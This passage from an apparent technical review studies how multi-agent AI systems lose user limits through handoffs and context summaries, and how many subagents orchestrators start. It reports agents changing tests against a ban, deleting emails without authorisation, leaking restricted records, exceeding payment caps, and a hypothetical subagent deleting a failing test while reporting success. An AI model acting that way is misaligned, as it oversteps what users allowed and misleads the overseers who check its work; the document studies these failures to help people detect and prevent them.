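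Some of this disagreement reflects different ideas of a good strategy. If an agent starts a task by writing code, one expert may think it should have searched the web first, while another finds the choice acceptable. The way the question was asked also contributed to the disagreement. In and colleagues asked for every faulty step and deliberately gave no guidance on how to choose among them. Chen and colleagues asked for one step under a fixed rule, and their annotators agreed fairly well before any discussion. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. A clear definition can apparently settle many cases, though not all. *DeFA* (2026) notes that even some runs in *Who&When Pro* have more than one acceptable answer.

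In and colleagues kept all the experts' answers and ranked the steps by how many experts had marked them. They ran each judge model three times and ranked its answers the same way. The score for matching the experts' ranking runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for putting the steps that more experts had marked near the top. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on Magentic-One and 0.79 on the automatic teams, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Combining different models raised the best scores to 0.50 and 0.82.

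In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks understated how well language models attribute failures. Their results support this only in part, because their scoring gives partial credit to rankings that would count as misses on Who&When, and they tested newer models. A score of 0.44 is well above chance, but the models' rankings still differ substantially from the experts'.

When a limit is broken, a ranked list of steps where the failure may have begun could be more useful than a single answer. In the login trace, readers could reasonably mark the brief, the edit or the approval as that step, and a developer may want to change all three.

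### Broken limits that attribution misses

A judge that looks for a visible wrong action will probably blame the subagent that changed the test. The developer might then instruct that subagent never to edit tests, but the orchestrator would still leave the user's next limit out of the brief it writes. The brief in step 1 looks reasonable on its own, and a reader can see what is missing only by comparing it with the user's request.

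Methods that follow information through a trace have a similar weakness. EMFA links steps when one agent uses something another produced, so a ban that never reached the subagent creates no link. But EMFA first lists the requirements in the user's request, such as a date or a numerical condition. A developer could extend that list to include limits on conduct and check each brief against it.

Attribution also normally starts from failed runs. Chen and colleagues collected 380 runs and kept only the 220 failures, so their benchmark cannot show whether agents broke limits in the other 160. In Naagarajan and Streif's customer-service runs, success depended only on the final state of the database, so an agent could make a forbidden change, undo it and still succeed. If the only test in the login example is whether users can log in, the four-step run counts as a success, so nobody looks for a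 decisive error.

A developer who checks every limit in every run, as in the labelling procedure described earlier, can instead find the earliest step at which a correction would have prevented each broken limit. For the ban on changing tests, that is step 1, which contains the brief. If the orchestrator had also started a third subagent, the decisive error for the effort limit would be at the step where it did so. One run can therefore have several decisive errors, each for a different limit, even if the user got the result they wanted.

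### What a trace has to record

TraceElephant's records include the task, the system's design, each agent's prompts and tools, and the full input, output and tool results at every step. Finding a broken limit also requires the user's exact words and a record of who started or approved what.

| Record | What it can establish in the login example |
|---|---|
| The user's messages, word for word | The user banned changes to tests |
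| The exact input to each agent at each step, including any summary of older text | Whether the orchestrator still had the ban when it wrote the brief |
| Every brief, with its sender and recipient | The orchestrator left out the ban |
| Every tool call and its result, including edits later undone | The subagent changed a test |
| Every start of an agent, and which agent started it | Whether the orchestrator kept to two subagents |
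| Every approval, with its sender and the version approved | Whether the reviewer approved the final patch |
| Each agent's standing instructions and permissions | Whether the reviewer's job included checking the user's limits |

The developer has to keep these records for successful runs too, at least until someone has checked whether the agents kept to the limits. Otherwise, the evidence may be gone by the time the user notices the changed test.

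Even a complete trace may leave several explanations open. *CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents from their failures, reruns a failed case where possible and varies the model, the instructions and the tools independently. If this doesn't isolate the cause, CARE records the case as "multi-cause or unknown" to avoid training the model to work around a broken tool. In the login example, a developer could keep the model and tools the same and add only the missing ban to the brief. If the subagent still changed the test in most reruns, the omission alone would not explain the failure.

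## Testing whether a limit survives a handoff

Rerunning a subagent with the missing ban added to its brief tests a single handoff after it has failed. A planned experiment in four steps can show more generally whether handoffs weaken limits.

1. Fix a limit before the run, and list the actions it forbids.
2. Confirm that the first agent recognises the limit. Otherwise, a later breach may come from a misunderstanding that had nothing to do with the handoff.
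3. Change only the handoff. Keep the task, the permissions and the available actions the same.
4. Record separately whether the text that reaches the next agent still presents the limit as binding, and whether that agent obeys it.

The two results in step 4 can differ. A subagent may receive the ban on changing tests and change one anyway, or it may never receive the ban and happen to leave the tests alone. A developer who checks only the edits would count the second case as a success, although another agent given the same text might well change a test.

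### An experiment with missing approvals

Sun, Wang and colleagues ran this test on invented office tasks in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026). In one, an agent has to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline. Company policy requires security approval to share such a summary outside the company, and nobody has given that approval.

The researchers describe each limit with four fields. In this example, the stop status bars the agent from sending the summary for now. The prerequisite is the missing approval, and the responsible authority is whoever can grant it. The fallback is what the agent may do in the meantime, in this case request approval.

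Each run had three stages. A reviewer agent read the full policy and identified the limit. Another model call wrote the handoff, such as a summary, plan or note. An executor agent then read the handoff and chose from a fixed list of actions. The executor could see the goal and the pressure to finish, but not the full policy or whether anyone had given approval, so it depended on the handoff to learn about the limit.

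The main experiment had 1,296 runs with six model configurations, and the reviewer had identified the limit correctly in all of them. In 336 control runs, the handoff passed the limit on directly. In the other 960, the researchers changed it in one of ten ways. In "ownership deferral", for example, the handoff leaves the next agent to resolve the missing approval, so a named person's duty becomes a check that the agent may or may not make.

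A handoff counted as preserving the limit if it treated the limit as active, kept the prerequisite and the fallback, and did not reduce the limit to a caveat or something to check later. It counted as weakening the limit if it failed this test and showed a specific fault, such as softer wording or a missing field. The "weakened" figures below therefore include limits that disappeared.

| How the handoff treated the limit | Runs | Limit weakened | Executor chose a forbidden action |
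|---|---|---|---|
| Passed it on directly | 336 | 0% | 0% |
| Left the approval to the next agent | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Cited a similar past case | 120 | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Compressed it repeatedly | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compressed it but kept a fixed set of fields | 72 | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeatedly described the action as low risk | 72 | 76.4% | 33.3% |

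A weakened limit often still appeared in the handoff. In the vendor example, the handoff mentioned the missing approval but described it as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledged that approval was missing and asked to send the summary.

Repeated compression weakened more limits than ownership deferral but led to about half as many forbidden actions, perhaps partly because many executors still had a harmless fallback. Repeated compression removed or weakened the stop status in 86.1% of runs but the fallback in only 54.2%. When compression kept a fixed set of fields, it lost the fallback in only 2.8% of runs, and no executor chose a forbidden action.

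The averages also combine very different results from individual models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the researchers ran with and without its reasoning mode, accounted for a third of the runs but about 80% of the forbidden actions. With GPT-5.4-mini, 22.7% of all handoffs weakened the limit, but the executor never chose a forbidden action.

### Repairing the text or checking the action

Sun and colleagues then tested two kinds of repair on 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged. One restored missing fields in the text. The other left the text alone and changed what the executor had to check before acting. They ran each handoff through two executor setups, which gave 128 runs for each repair.

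| Repair | Executor recognised the limit | Executor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| Restore all four fields | 99.2% | 0% |
| Restore all except the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| Restore all except the prerequisite | 90.6% | 0% |
| Restore all except the authority | 92.2% | 0% |
| Restore all except the fallback | 91.4% | 0% |
| Leave the text, add a simple authorisation check | 77.3% | 1.6% |
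| Leave the text, require a request for human approval | 85.9% | 0% |

The simple authorisation check worked almost as well as restoring the text, with forbidden actions in only two of 128 runs. But 95.3% of the handoffs were still damaged. The check protected one decision by one agent, so any other agent that later used the same text would have needed its own check.

In a separate experiment with newly written handoffs, the researchers restored one field at a time. With no field restored, the executor chose a forbidden action in 81.2% of runs. Restoring the stop status alone reduced this to zero, the fallback alone to 10.9%, the authority alone to 21.9% and the prerequisite alone to only 73.4%. Stating that approval was missing apparently made little difference unless the text also made clear that the executor had to stop.

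The executor's instructions may explain much of the stop status's effect. Sun and colleagues told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative, to choose a safe alternative if it contained an explicit stop, and to proceed despite caveats. An executor that followed these instructions would proceed whenever a handoff had turned a stop into a caveat. An agent with more freedom might have asked about the caveat or ignored an explicit stop. The repairs also changed more than one thing. When the researchers restored the fallback, they also replaced the handoff's recommended action with a safe one.

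The researchers imposed the transformations, so the damage rates don't estimate how often handoffs fail in practice. The tasks were synthetic, and the executor picked an action from a list without using real tools. In the repeated-compression runs, a single model response simulated every step, rather than a real chain of agents passing the text along. The authority field is also hard to score. A panel of five model judges agreed with the automatic scoring on 93% of handoffs overall but on only 65% for that field.

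The experiment shows that a limit can lose its force in a handoff even when the agent handing off the task understood it correctly. Small replications, with eight runs per condition, gave similar results in two common agent frameworks, AutoGen and LangGraph.

### An unapproved discount

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built simulated company workflows in which the agents write their own handoffs as part of the job. In one workflow, a finance manager says in a meeting that they are personally inclined to support an 18% discount for a customer. Only the pricing committee can approve the discount, and nobody has asked it to.

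The first agent reads the meeting transcript and writes a summary. Other agents use the summary to update the customer database, prepare a sales forecast and draft an email to the customer. A sales agent then decides whether to send the email. None of the later agents sees the transcript. The researchers ran the workflow 150 times with ten models, and a judge model checked each document for five kinds of error.

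| What the document got wrong | First summary | Customer database | Final email |
|---|---|---|---|
| How certain the support was | 93.8% | 54.9% | 36.0% |
| Whether anyone had approved the discount | 2.1% | 28.7% | 25.0% |
| Whether anyone had requested approval | 6.2% | 10.0% | 22.2% |
| Which issues were still open | 18.5% | 31.3% | 34.0% |
| Scope | 0% | 3.3% | 3.0% |

The percentages cover only documents to which the question applied, so the decline in the first row does not mean that later agents recovered the manager's doubt.

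The 93.8% figure means that 137 of 146 first summaries left out the manager's hedge. Only three misstated the decision, so nearly all of them left out the hedge without claiming that the discount was approved. "Scope" appears to mean the details of what the discount covers, because Ma and colleagues use it as an example of content that survives while its qualifications change. It does not measure limits on what agents may do, so the low figures are not evidence that such limits survive handoffs.

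The results therefore don't conflict with Sun and colleagues' findings. In both studies, the subject of a statement often survived while its force changed. The closest equivalent to the stop status is whether anyone had approved the discount, because the lack of approval was the reason not to promise it. Errors about approval rose from 2.1% in the first summary to 28.7% in the database. The database had a status field with only four options, none of which could express "one manager likes the idea and the committee hasn't been asked", and a note of at most 200 characters. Even if a summary states a limit accurately, the limit can disappear when an agent enters it into a form.

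Adding four fields to the database did not help. A false status reached the customer in 12 of 30 runs, compared with 9 of 30 at baseline, a difference that could be chance. When the database and the summary disagreed, the agent that merged them chose the version closer to a commitment in 41 of 50 cases.

A false status reached the customer in 38 of the 150 runs. The status had gone wrong earlier in 96 runs, and later agents caught the error in 60 of them, most often when the sales agent decided whether to send the email. Checking only the email would have missed the errors in those 60 runs.

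### Permissions and totals

Another EAIR workflow tests delegation more directly. An employee's assistant passes a legitimate question to a specialist agent in personnel, finance or security. The specialist can open records that the employee is not allowed to see, and the assistant's request doesn't include the employee's permissions. Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs.

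The specialist could send questions back to the assistant's side, and would have received a reliable answer if it had asked about the employee's permissions. Agents sent questions back in only six runs, and never about permissions. The setup made leaks likely, because the specialist had instructions to give complete answers and trust the assistant. Still, the agents rarely noticed that a limit might be missing.

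Ma and colleagues then required every request to include the employee's identity and the list of facts the employee could see. None of 20 new runs leaked restricted information, but this doesn't show that the specialist read and obeyed the list every time. In one run, the specialist never answered because the software rejected three incorrectly formatted requests, and the assistant relied on a public directory instead.

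Copying a limit into every handoff can also fail if the limit applies to a total. In a third workflow, five service agents could each pay a customer up to $20 without approval, but company policy capped the total at $40 per quarter. In 47 of 60 runs, the payments exceeded the cap although no single payment was too large. The agents had to search for the handbook that contained the policy. Even so, in 33 of the 48 runs that broke the cap in any way, the agent whose payment crossed it could already see how much the others had paid.

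The cap of two subagents in the login example is also a total. If the orchestrator copies "start at most two subagents" into both subagents' briefs, each could start two more without breaking its instructions, for a total of six.

### When an agent summarises its own work

The same test applies to an agent that continues from a summary of its own earlier work, because it depends on that summary much as a subagent depends on a brief.

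Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and added, "don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions before its context was summarised. Afterwards, it received a scripted user message to continue, which did not authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

The summary kept the limit in 25 sessions and lost it in 75. The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the limit survived (8%) and 28 of the 75 where it was lost (37%). In the other 47 sessions where the limit was lost, the agent deleted nothing, so checking only the inbox would have missed the problem.

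When the user restated the limit after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. Restating the limit was much less effective than in Sun and colleagues' experiment, where restoring it eliminated forbidden actions. The executor in that experiment was explicitly told to obey any stop in the handoff, which probably explains part of the difference.

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues found that summarising methods kept an average of 17% of users' standing instructions, which included preferences and style rules as well as limits on actions. Storing the instructions separately and adding them back after each summary kept more than 90%.

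*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that summaries of real programming sessions dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do about six times as often as instructions about what to build. The researchers point out that an agent can reread its files to see what it has built, but a limit may exist only in the conversation. In a separate benchmark with three rules against cheating, about one of the three was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth.

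Summaries can also add limits or permissions that never existed. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) tested two small open models on synthetic tasks with a known list of permissions. Two AI readers confirmed an invented restriction in 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of the other's, and a false approval in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. One summary recorded a withdrawn approval for a change as still valid. These rates are minimums because the readers checked only summaries that a program had flagged.

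Chu then restarted the agent from the same point with the false approval replaced by neutral filler. Unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 of 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 of 48 in a later set. The first comparison needs some caution because Chu decided to pool its two sets of runs after seeing the results. The method is a strong version of the handoff test because only the edited text differs between the two runs.

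### Notes written from earlier notes

In a long chain, each agent may write its handoff from the previous agent's note without seeing the original request. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured the harm this does, using 56 small text games whose rules the player has to discover. A single agent played eight rounds and remembered all of them. In a separate chain of eight agents, each played one round and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next.

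Across all the games, GPT-6.1 Sol scored an average of 4.41 out of 5 in the later rounds when one agent remembered everything, and 3.77 in the chain. Liu then looked for the source of the loss in the ten games with the largest gap for each model. For GPT-6.1 Sol, these were the average scores:

| What the agents could use | Score |
|---|---|
| A 300-character note, written from the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
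| A 300-character note, written from the record of every round so far | 3.47 |
| The full record of every earlier round, with no note | 4.29 |
| One agent's own memory of all the rounds | 4.24 |

Passing the game to a new agent caused no measurable loss if the agent had the full record. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous note. Letting the note writer read the full record recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol, 82% for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. These shares may be somewhat high because they come from games chosen for their large losses. Across all 56 games, the share recovered for GPT-6.1 Sol was about 61%. Asking for a better-organised note helped very little.

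The agents had to discover these rules, whereas a user states a limit outright. An agent may leave out a rule because it hasn't worked it out yet, but it can put a user's limit in the first note. The loss could therefore be smaller for limits. However, a later agent may rediscover a lost rule by playing the game, while nothing in the login code would reveal that the user had forbidden changes to the tests.

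Even a small loss at each step adds up. When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a rule correctly, the next note also did so 89% of the time. If a limit survived each rewriting at that rate, independently of the others, its chance of surviving seven rewritings would be

0.89⁷ ≈ 0.44

Liu recommends keeping the full record outside the agents' context windows and giving it to whichever agent writes the next summary. To preserve a limit, that agent may need only the user's original message. An orchestrator can copy the limit from that message into every brief, however many summaries came in between.

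### Constraint drift

In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call losses like these constraint drift, which they define as a safety limit's loss of "operational force" over the course of a run. A limit has this force when it is available at the moment of action and tied to the permission under which the agent acts. It must also be possible to check the action against the limit and to reconstruct afterwards why the system allowed the action.

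They distinguish five modes, which can overlap. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Mode | What goes wrong | How it could happen while fixing the login |
|---|---|---|
| Memory drift | A summary or memory omits the limit or makes it vague | "Do not change tests" becomes "be careful with tests" |
| Authority drift | Permission widens as work passes between agents | A subagent with permission to read server settings also edits them |
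| Information-flow drift | Restricted information enters a message, shared memory or a tool call | An agent copies a user's password from the logs into a brief |
| Accountability drift | The records can't establish who allowed an action, or why | The trace contains an approval but not its sender |
| Utility-induced drift | The system gives up a limit to improve its apparent success | A subagent deletes a failing test and reports that all tests pass |

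The modes cover more than the wording of handoffs. Checking the four fields would reveal memory drift in a brief, but not a password in the same brief or an approval without a sender. Li and colleagues present the modes as a diagnostic aid and don't estimate how common each one is.

AgentLeak is a benchmark of privacy leaks between agents. In 4,979 recorded runs, forbidden information appeared in 27.2% of final answers, and agents' messages to each other contained it in 68.8% of runs. Filtering the final answers cut their leak rate to 2.9% but did not change the rate for messages. Filtering messages and shared memory as well reduced the share of runs with a leak anywhere from 68.9% to 5.7%.

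This shows how much a check on the final answer can miss. It is weaker evidence for constraint drift, because an agent may have leaked information after losing a limit, despite a clear limit, or without ever receiving one. The researchers also applied the filters to finished recordings, so they could not see how the agents would have behaved with less information. The replay covers only information flow and accountability. It does not test delegated authority or the signed limits that Li and colleagues propose for software to check before critical actions.

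### The login limits after two handoffs

The same test can track the limits in the login example across two handoffs. Suppose the orchestrator briefs one subagent to find the cause of the bug, and that subagent writes a note for a second subagent, which has to fix it. The user's original request doesn't include all four fields, so the user first adds the missing ones to each limit. The ban on changing tests becomes: "Do not change any test unless I agree. If a test looks out of date, leave it alone and report it to me." This contains a stop status, a prerequisite (agreement), an authority (the user) and a fallback (report the test).

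The user completes the other limits in the same way. The orchestrator then lists them all correctly when asked, which confirms that it had identified them before it wrote the brief.

| Limit | Orchestrator's brief | Fields kept | First subagent's note | Fields kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes to tests | "Nobody may change a test unless the user agrees." | Stop status, prerequisite, authority | "One test expects the old behaviour. Check whether to update it." | None |
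| Edits only under src/auth | "Edit only src/auth. If the fix needs another file, report back." | Stop status, fallback | "The relevant code is in src/auth." | None |
| Only the reviewer approves the final patch | "The patch is not final until the reviewer approves it. Leave it as a draft until then." | All four | "The patch is not final until the reviewer approves it." | Stop status, prerequisite, authority |
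| At most two subagents | "Do not start other agents. Report any work that is left." | Stop status, fallback | Nothing | None |

In the note, the ban on changing tests has become a decision for the second subagent, as in ownership deferral, and the src/auth limit has become a hint about where to look. A word search would suggest that both limits had survived, because the note still mentions tests and src/auth. The brief had already lost some fields, although it kept the stop status for every limit. By Sun and colleagues' stricter standard, only the reviewer's role limit would count as preserved in the brief, because the other three limits each lack a prerequisite or a fallback.

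The developer then has to measure what the second subagent does, for example by starting it 20 times from the same files with the note as written and 20 times with the user's full wording added. A third set of runs, with a neutral sentence of similar length in place of the user's wording, would show whether a longer note changes the subagent's behaviour by itself. For each run, the developer checks any approvals, any new agents and every edit, including edits the subagent later undid.

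Suppose the subagent changes a test in 12 of 20 runs with the original note and in one of 20 with the full wording. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand, by Fisher's exact test. A result of five against three could easily be chance. The note would need repair even if the subagent left the tests alone in every run, because a reviewer working from it would have no reason to object to a changed test.

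## Controlling how many subagents an orchestrator starts

In June 2025, Anthropic reported that early versions of its research system made errors such as starting 50 subagents for a simple query. The company found that agents struggle to judge how much effort a task deserves, so it wrote scaling rules into their prompts.

| Kind of query | Number of agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a simple fact | 1 | 3–10 |
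| Making a direct comparison | 2–4 subagents | 10–15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10 subagents, with clearly divided work | No figure given |

Under these rules, a comparison takes between 20 and 60 tool calls in total. Fifty subagents making only three calls each would make 150 calls for a question that should need at most ten.

The rules only guide the lead agent. They set no upper limit on subagents for complex research, and the agent can still mistake a simple question for a complex one. Anthropic says the rules help keep the agent from putting too much effort into simple queries, a common problem in early versions, but it doesn't report how often this happened before or after it added them.

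### What the extra agents buy

Anthropic had good reason to let the lead agent delegate, because Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on the company's internal research evaluation. This is a relative gain, and Anthropic doesn't give the underlying scores. If the single agent had scored 40%, for example, the system with subagents would have scored about 76%. On one task, identifying every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the lead agent found the answers by dividing the work among subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

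Anthropic's agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many. These figures suggest that a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, although the two averages may come from different kinds of task.

Much of the benefit may come from this extra token use. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. The company argues that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem. The 90.2% figure therefore doesn't show how much a single agent would have gained from a larger token budget. Anthropic also got a larger performance gain from upgrading Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 than from doubling the older model's token budget.

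One agent has enough tokens to find a simple fact. Extra subagents use more tokens and give the orchestrator more reports to read, but are unlikely to improve the answer.

### How readily different models delegate

The tendency persisted in newer models. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, as of November 2026, warns that Claude Opus 4.6 has a strong tendency to use subagents. The model may start some to explore a program's code when a single text search would be faster.

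Opus 4.7, by contrast, may start fewer subagents by default. Miraflow, a software vendor, reported this in a guide but gave no counts, so the claim is weaker evidence than a statement from the model's developer.

*Prompting Claude Opus 5*, a guide from Anthropic, says that Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models. It advises developers to tell the model when delegation is worthwhile, or to set limits in software. Its sample instruction reserves subagents for large, independent tasks that can run in parallel, and tells the model not to delegate work it could finish in a handful of tool calls or use subagents to check its own work. The Zed code editor similarly tells agents to do simple tasks themselves, an instruction added in a code change titled *agent: Clarify sub-agent delegation guidance*.

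Advice for one model can be wrong for another. Fable 5 also starts parallel subagents more readily than its predecessors, but Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends using them frequently. It also recommends separate subagents for checking long pieces of work, because they tend to do better than a model criticising itself. For Opus 5, Anthropic tells developers to remove such instructions, because the model already checks its work and the extra checking wastes tokens. A developer who moves a prompt unchanged from Fable 5 to Opus 5 could therefore cause over-delegation.

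Anthropic's advice for Fable 5.1 is about whether the lead agent should wait for its subagents, not how many it should start. On coding tasks, Anthropic found that letting the lead agent continue while its subagents run reduces average completion time at similar quality and cost. Anthropic gives less information about its newest models. It lists subagent delegation among the ways Fable 5.2 differs from earlier models but doesn't say whether Fable 5.2 delegates more or less, and it doesn't list delegation among the differences for Opus 5.5.

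Correcting excessive delegation can also make a model delegate too little. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code runs Opus 5 with its standard system prompt, it adds a line telling the model not to start subagents unless asked. Mercer (2026), in *Claude Code Opus 5 Not Using Subagents*, describes a bug report of 24 July 2026 in which a user objected to this line. Users who had set up specialist subagents and expected Claude to use them found it doing the work itself. Anthropic describes the model as quick to delegate, but the added line had apparently made it reluctant to do so.

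### Measuring needless and missed delegation

*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models delegate when they shouldn't, which can't be inferred from statements that a model delegates "more readily". It used 166 simulated office tasks, such as managing an online course, analysing sales data or surveying research papers. Annotators first judged that 89 tasks needed subagents and that a single agent could handle the other 77 efficiently. They wrote a delegation plan for each of the 89.

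This gives two error rates:

needless delegation = tasks delegated without need / 77

missed delegation = tasks not delegated despite need / 89

The researchers also ran every task with a single agent to compare cost and success. They convert each cost comparison into a score, U:

U = single-agent cost / (single-agent cost + multi-agent cost)

The multi-agent cost is therefore (1 − U) / U times the single-agent cost. GPT-5.6 Sol had a U of 0.274, so delegation made its tasks about 2.6 times as expensive. The table gives this ratio for all eight models. Its last two columns cover only tasks in which the model delegated, and the cost column includes only those that succeeded.

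| Model | Needless delegation, of 77 | Missed delegation, of 89 | Cost relative to a single agent | Change in successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72 | 7 | 2.6 times | −26% |
| GLM-5.3 | 50 | 8 | 1.5 times | +3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46 | 14 | 1.6 times | +19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44 | 15 | 2.0 times | +2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 39 | 24 | 2.1 times | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23 | 35 | 1.9 times | −15% |
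| Kimi K3 | 13 | 45 | 1.0 times | +29% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 7 | 71 | 1.7 times | −25% |

GPT-5.6 Sol delegated almost everything, including 72 of the 77 tasks that didn't need it, and did worse than it would have alone. Kimi K3 didn't delegate about half the tasks that the annotators would have delegated, but gained the most in success at no extra cost. But it isn't enough to delegate rarely, as MiniMax-M3 shows, although its last two figures are based on only 25 tasks. GLM-5.3 delegated needlessly in 50 tasks and still did slightly better than a single agent. The error rates are therefore a poor guide to how much harm the delegation did.

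They also depend heavily on how the developer describes the subagents. Ding and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash in several setups.

| Setup | Needless delegation, of 77 | Missed delegation, of 89 |
|---|---|---|
| Three general subagents: a planner, an explorer and a coder | 7 | 47 |
| The planner and six specialists, such as a financial analyst and a report builder | 44 | 15 |
| The three general subagents, with planning required first | 47 | 14 |
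| The annotators' plan included in the prompt | 1 | 2 |

With a longer list of specialists, the same model delegated much more, both when it should have and when it shouldn't have. Requiring a plan first had almost the same effect. The comparison of eight models used the specialist setup, and every orchestrator's prompt included examples of delegation, which may have encouraged some models more than others. The count of 72 needless delegations by GPT-5.6 Sol therefore applies to that setup. Newer versions of several of these models have since come out and may behave differently.

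Even with the annotators' plan, DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about 3.2 times as much as a single agent and succeeded about equally often. It was modestly faster, needing about 13% fewer critical steps, which count the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each parallel batch. The annotators had designed their plans to run as much work as possible in parallel and to keep bulky material out of the orchestrator's context, not to save money, so cheaper plans might do as well.

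Across all eight models, there were 1,328 pairs of runs. The system with subagents available succeeded where the single agent failed in 130 pairs, and failed where the single agent succeeded in 124. In more than half of those 124 pairs, the orchestrator passed along a subagent's failure. Subagents helped most by keeping bulky material out of the orchestrator's context and by doing separate parts of a task in parallel.

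Ding and colleagues counted 625 pairs as benefits, but in 305 of them the orchestrator did all the work itself. They suggest that a prompt about delegation sometimes leads a model to a better solution on its own. Ordinary variation between runs could explain much of this, because when the same agent runs twice, one run is usually cheaper than the other. Ding and colleagues counted another 254 pairs in which the orchestrator worked alone against the system with subagents.

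The study measures how many subagents a model starts less directly than whether it delegates at all. A task counts as delegated as soon as the orchestrator starts one subagent that does more than plan. When the researchers compare the subagents' jobs with the annotators' plan, they treat subagents that work on the same subtask in the same batch as one. Fifty subagents sent to find the same fact would therefore count as one needless delegation, just as a single subagent would, and the excess would show up mainly in the cost.

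Some tasks call for many subagents. The annotators' plan for one railway task uses 34, and their plans for tasks that only involve gathering information average 8.6. Whether 50 subagents are too many therefore depends on the query.

### Why MAST has no label for over-delegation

Cemri and colleagues deliberately left inefficiency out of MAST. Over-delegation also had little chance to appear in their runs, because the frameworks used preset roles and no orchestrator could decide to create 50 more agents. Ding and colleagues describe a wider shift since then from preset roles to orchestrators that plan and assign the work themselves.

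A new label would not be enough, because needless delegation is hard to recognise from a trace. A trace shows that the orchestrator started four subagents, but not whether one agent could have done the job. Ding and colleagues needed a plan written in advance to identify needless delegation, and a single-agent run to measure its effect. A developer can do the same on a small scale by recording how many subagents each task seems to need before reading its trace, and then running a sample of the tasks with delegation switched off.

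### Four kinds of cap

Software can limit the number of subagents even if the orchestrator misjudges the task. There are several kinds of cap, and each leaves something unrestricted.

| Cap | What it limits | What it still allows | Claude Code's setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total number | Subagents started during the whole run | A few subagents that work for hours | No limit |
| Number at once | Subagents running at the same moment | Any total, if they take turns | 20 by default |
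| Nesting depth | Levels of subagents below the orchestrator | Any number at each level | 3 by default |
| Tokens or money | Total spending | Many cheap subagents | Optional, in the kit for building agents |

The Claude Code figures come from Anthropic's online documentation as of late November 2026. They replace the five-level limit mentioned at the start, which the third-party guide Kno2gether described in June 2026 as fixed.

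To see why the depth matters, suppose that every agent starts b subagents and that nesting goes down d levels. The total is

b + b² + … + bᵈ

With five subagents per agent and three levels, that makes 5 + 25 + 125 = 155. With five levels, it would be 3,905.

A cap of 20 subagents at once doesn't prevent all 155 from starting. If each agent starts its subagents one at a time and waits for each to finish, only three are ever running, one at each level. The cap matters if the agents work in parallel, because the first two levels alone contain 30 subagents. When 20 subagents are running, Claude Code rejects the next one and returns an error message with an instruction not to retry. An agent that gets this error may do the work itself, which would reduce the total, but it can start more subagents once others have finished.

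The cap of 20 also has exceptions. Claude Code doesn't apply it in sessions that use its "ultracode" mode. Resumed subagents count toward the cap but aren't checked against it, so resuming finished subagents can push the number above 20. Some other features that run agents have separate limits.

Other products set their limits differently. A code change titled *feat: cap number of agents*, in a copy of the code for OpenAI's Codex programming agent, allows 12 subagents in total and doesn't let them start their own. Kno2gether later reported that Codex allows one level of subagents and six agents at once by default. The two sets of limits may come from different versions. Moonshot's open-source agent software Kimi-Code, which Ding and colleagues used, allows 128 subagents at once when the orchestrator starts them as a swarm. That limit protects the system from extreme overload but would not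 have prevented the 50 subagents in Anthropic's report.

A spending cap is the only one of the four that directly limits cost. Anthropic gives an example that switches nesting off, allows five subagents at once and stops the run when the estimated cost reaches $5. If each subagent cost 10 cents, that budget would cover 50 of them, excluding the orchestrator's own spending. The final cost can slightly exceed the cap, and the run stops even if the task is unfinished.

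In the login example, the user allows two subagents in total, not counting the reviewer. None of Claude Code's built-in caps matches this limit. A cap of two subagents running at once would let the orchestrator start a third after the first had finished. If the reviewer runs as a subagent, it would also take one of the two places. A depth limit of one would stop the subagents from starting their own, but the orchestrator could still start any number of them.

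A developer could enforce the limit more closely with a hook that counts every subagent started except the reviewer and rejects the third. Hooks in Claude Code's settings file also run inside subagents, so one shared counter could include subagents started by other subagents. The orchestrator could still resume the same two subagents repeatedly, since resuming a subagent doesn't start a new one. If the user is mainly concerned about cost, the hook should come with a spending cap.

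### Poor judgement or a broken cap

An orchestrator that starts too many subagents may have misjudged how much work the task needs, or it may have ignored a limit that the user or developer set. These are different failures, even if both runs start the same number of subagents.

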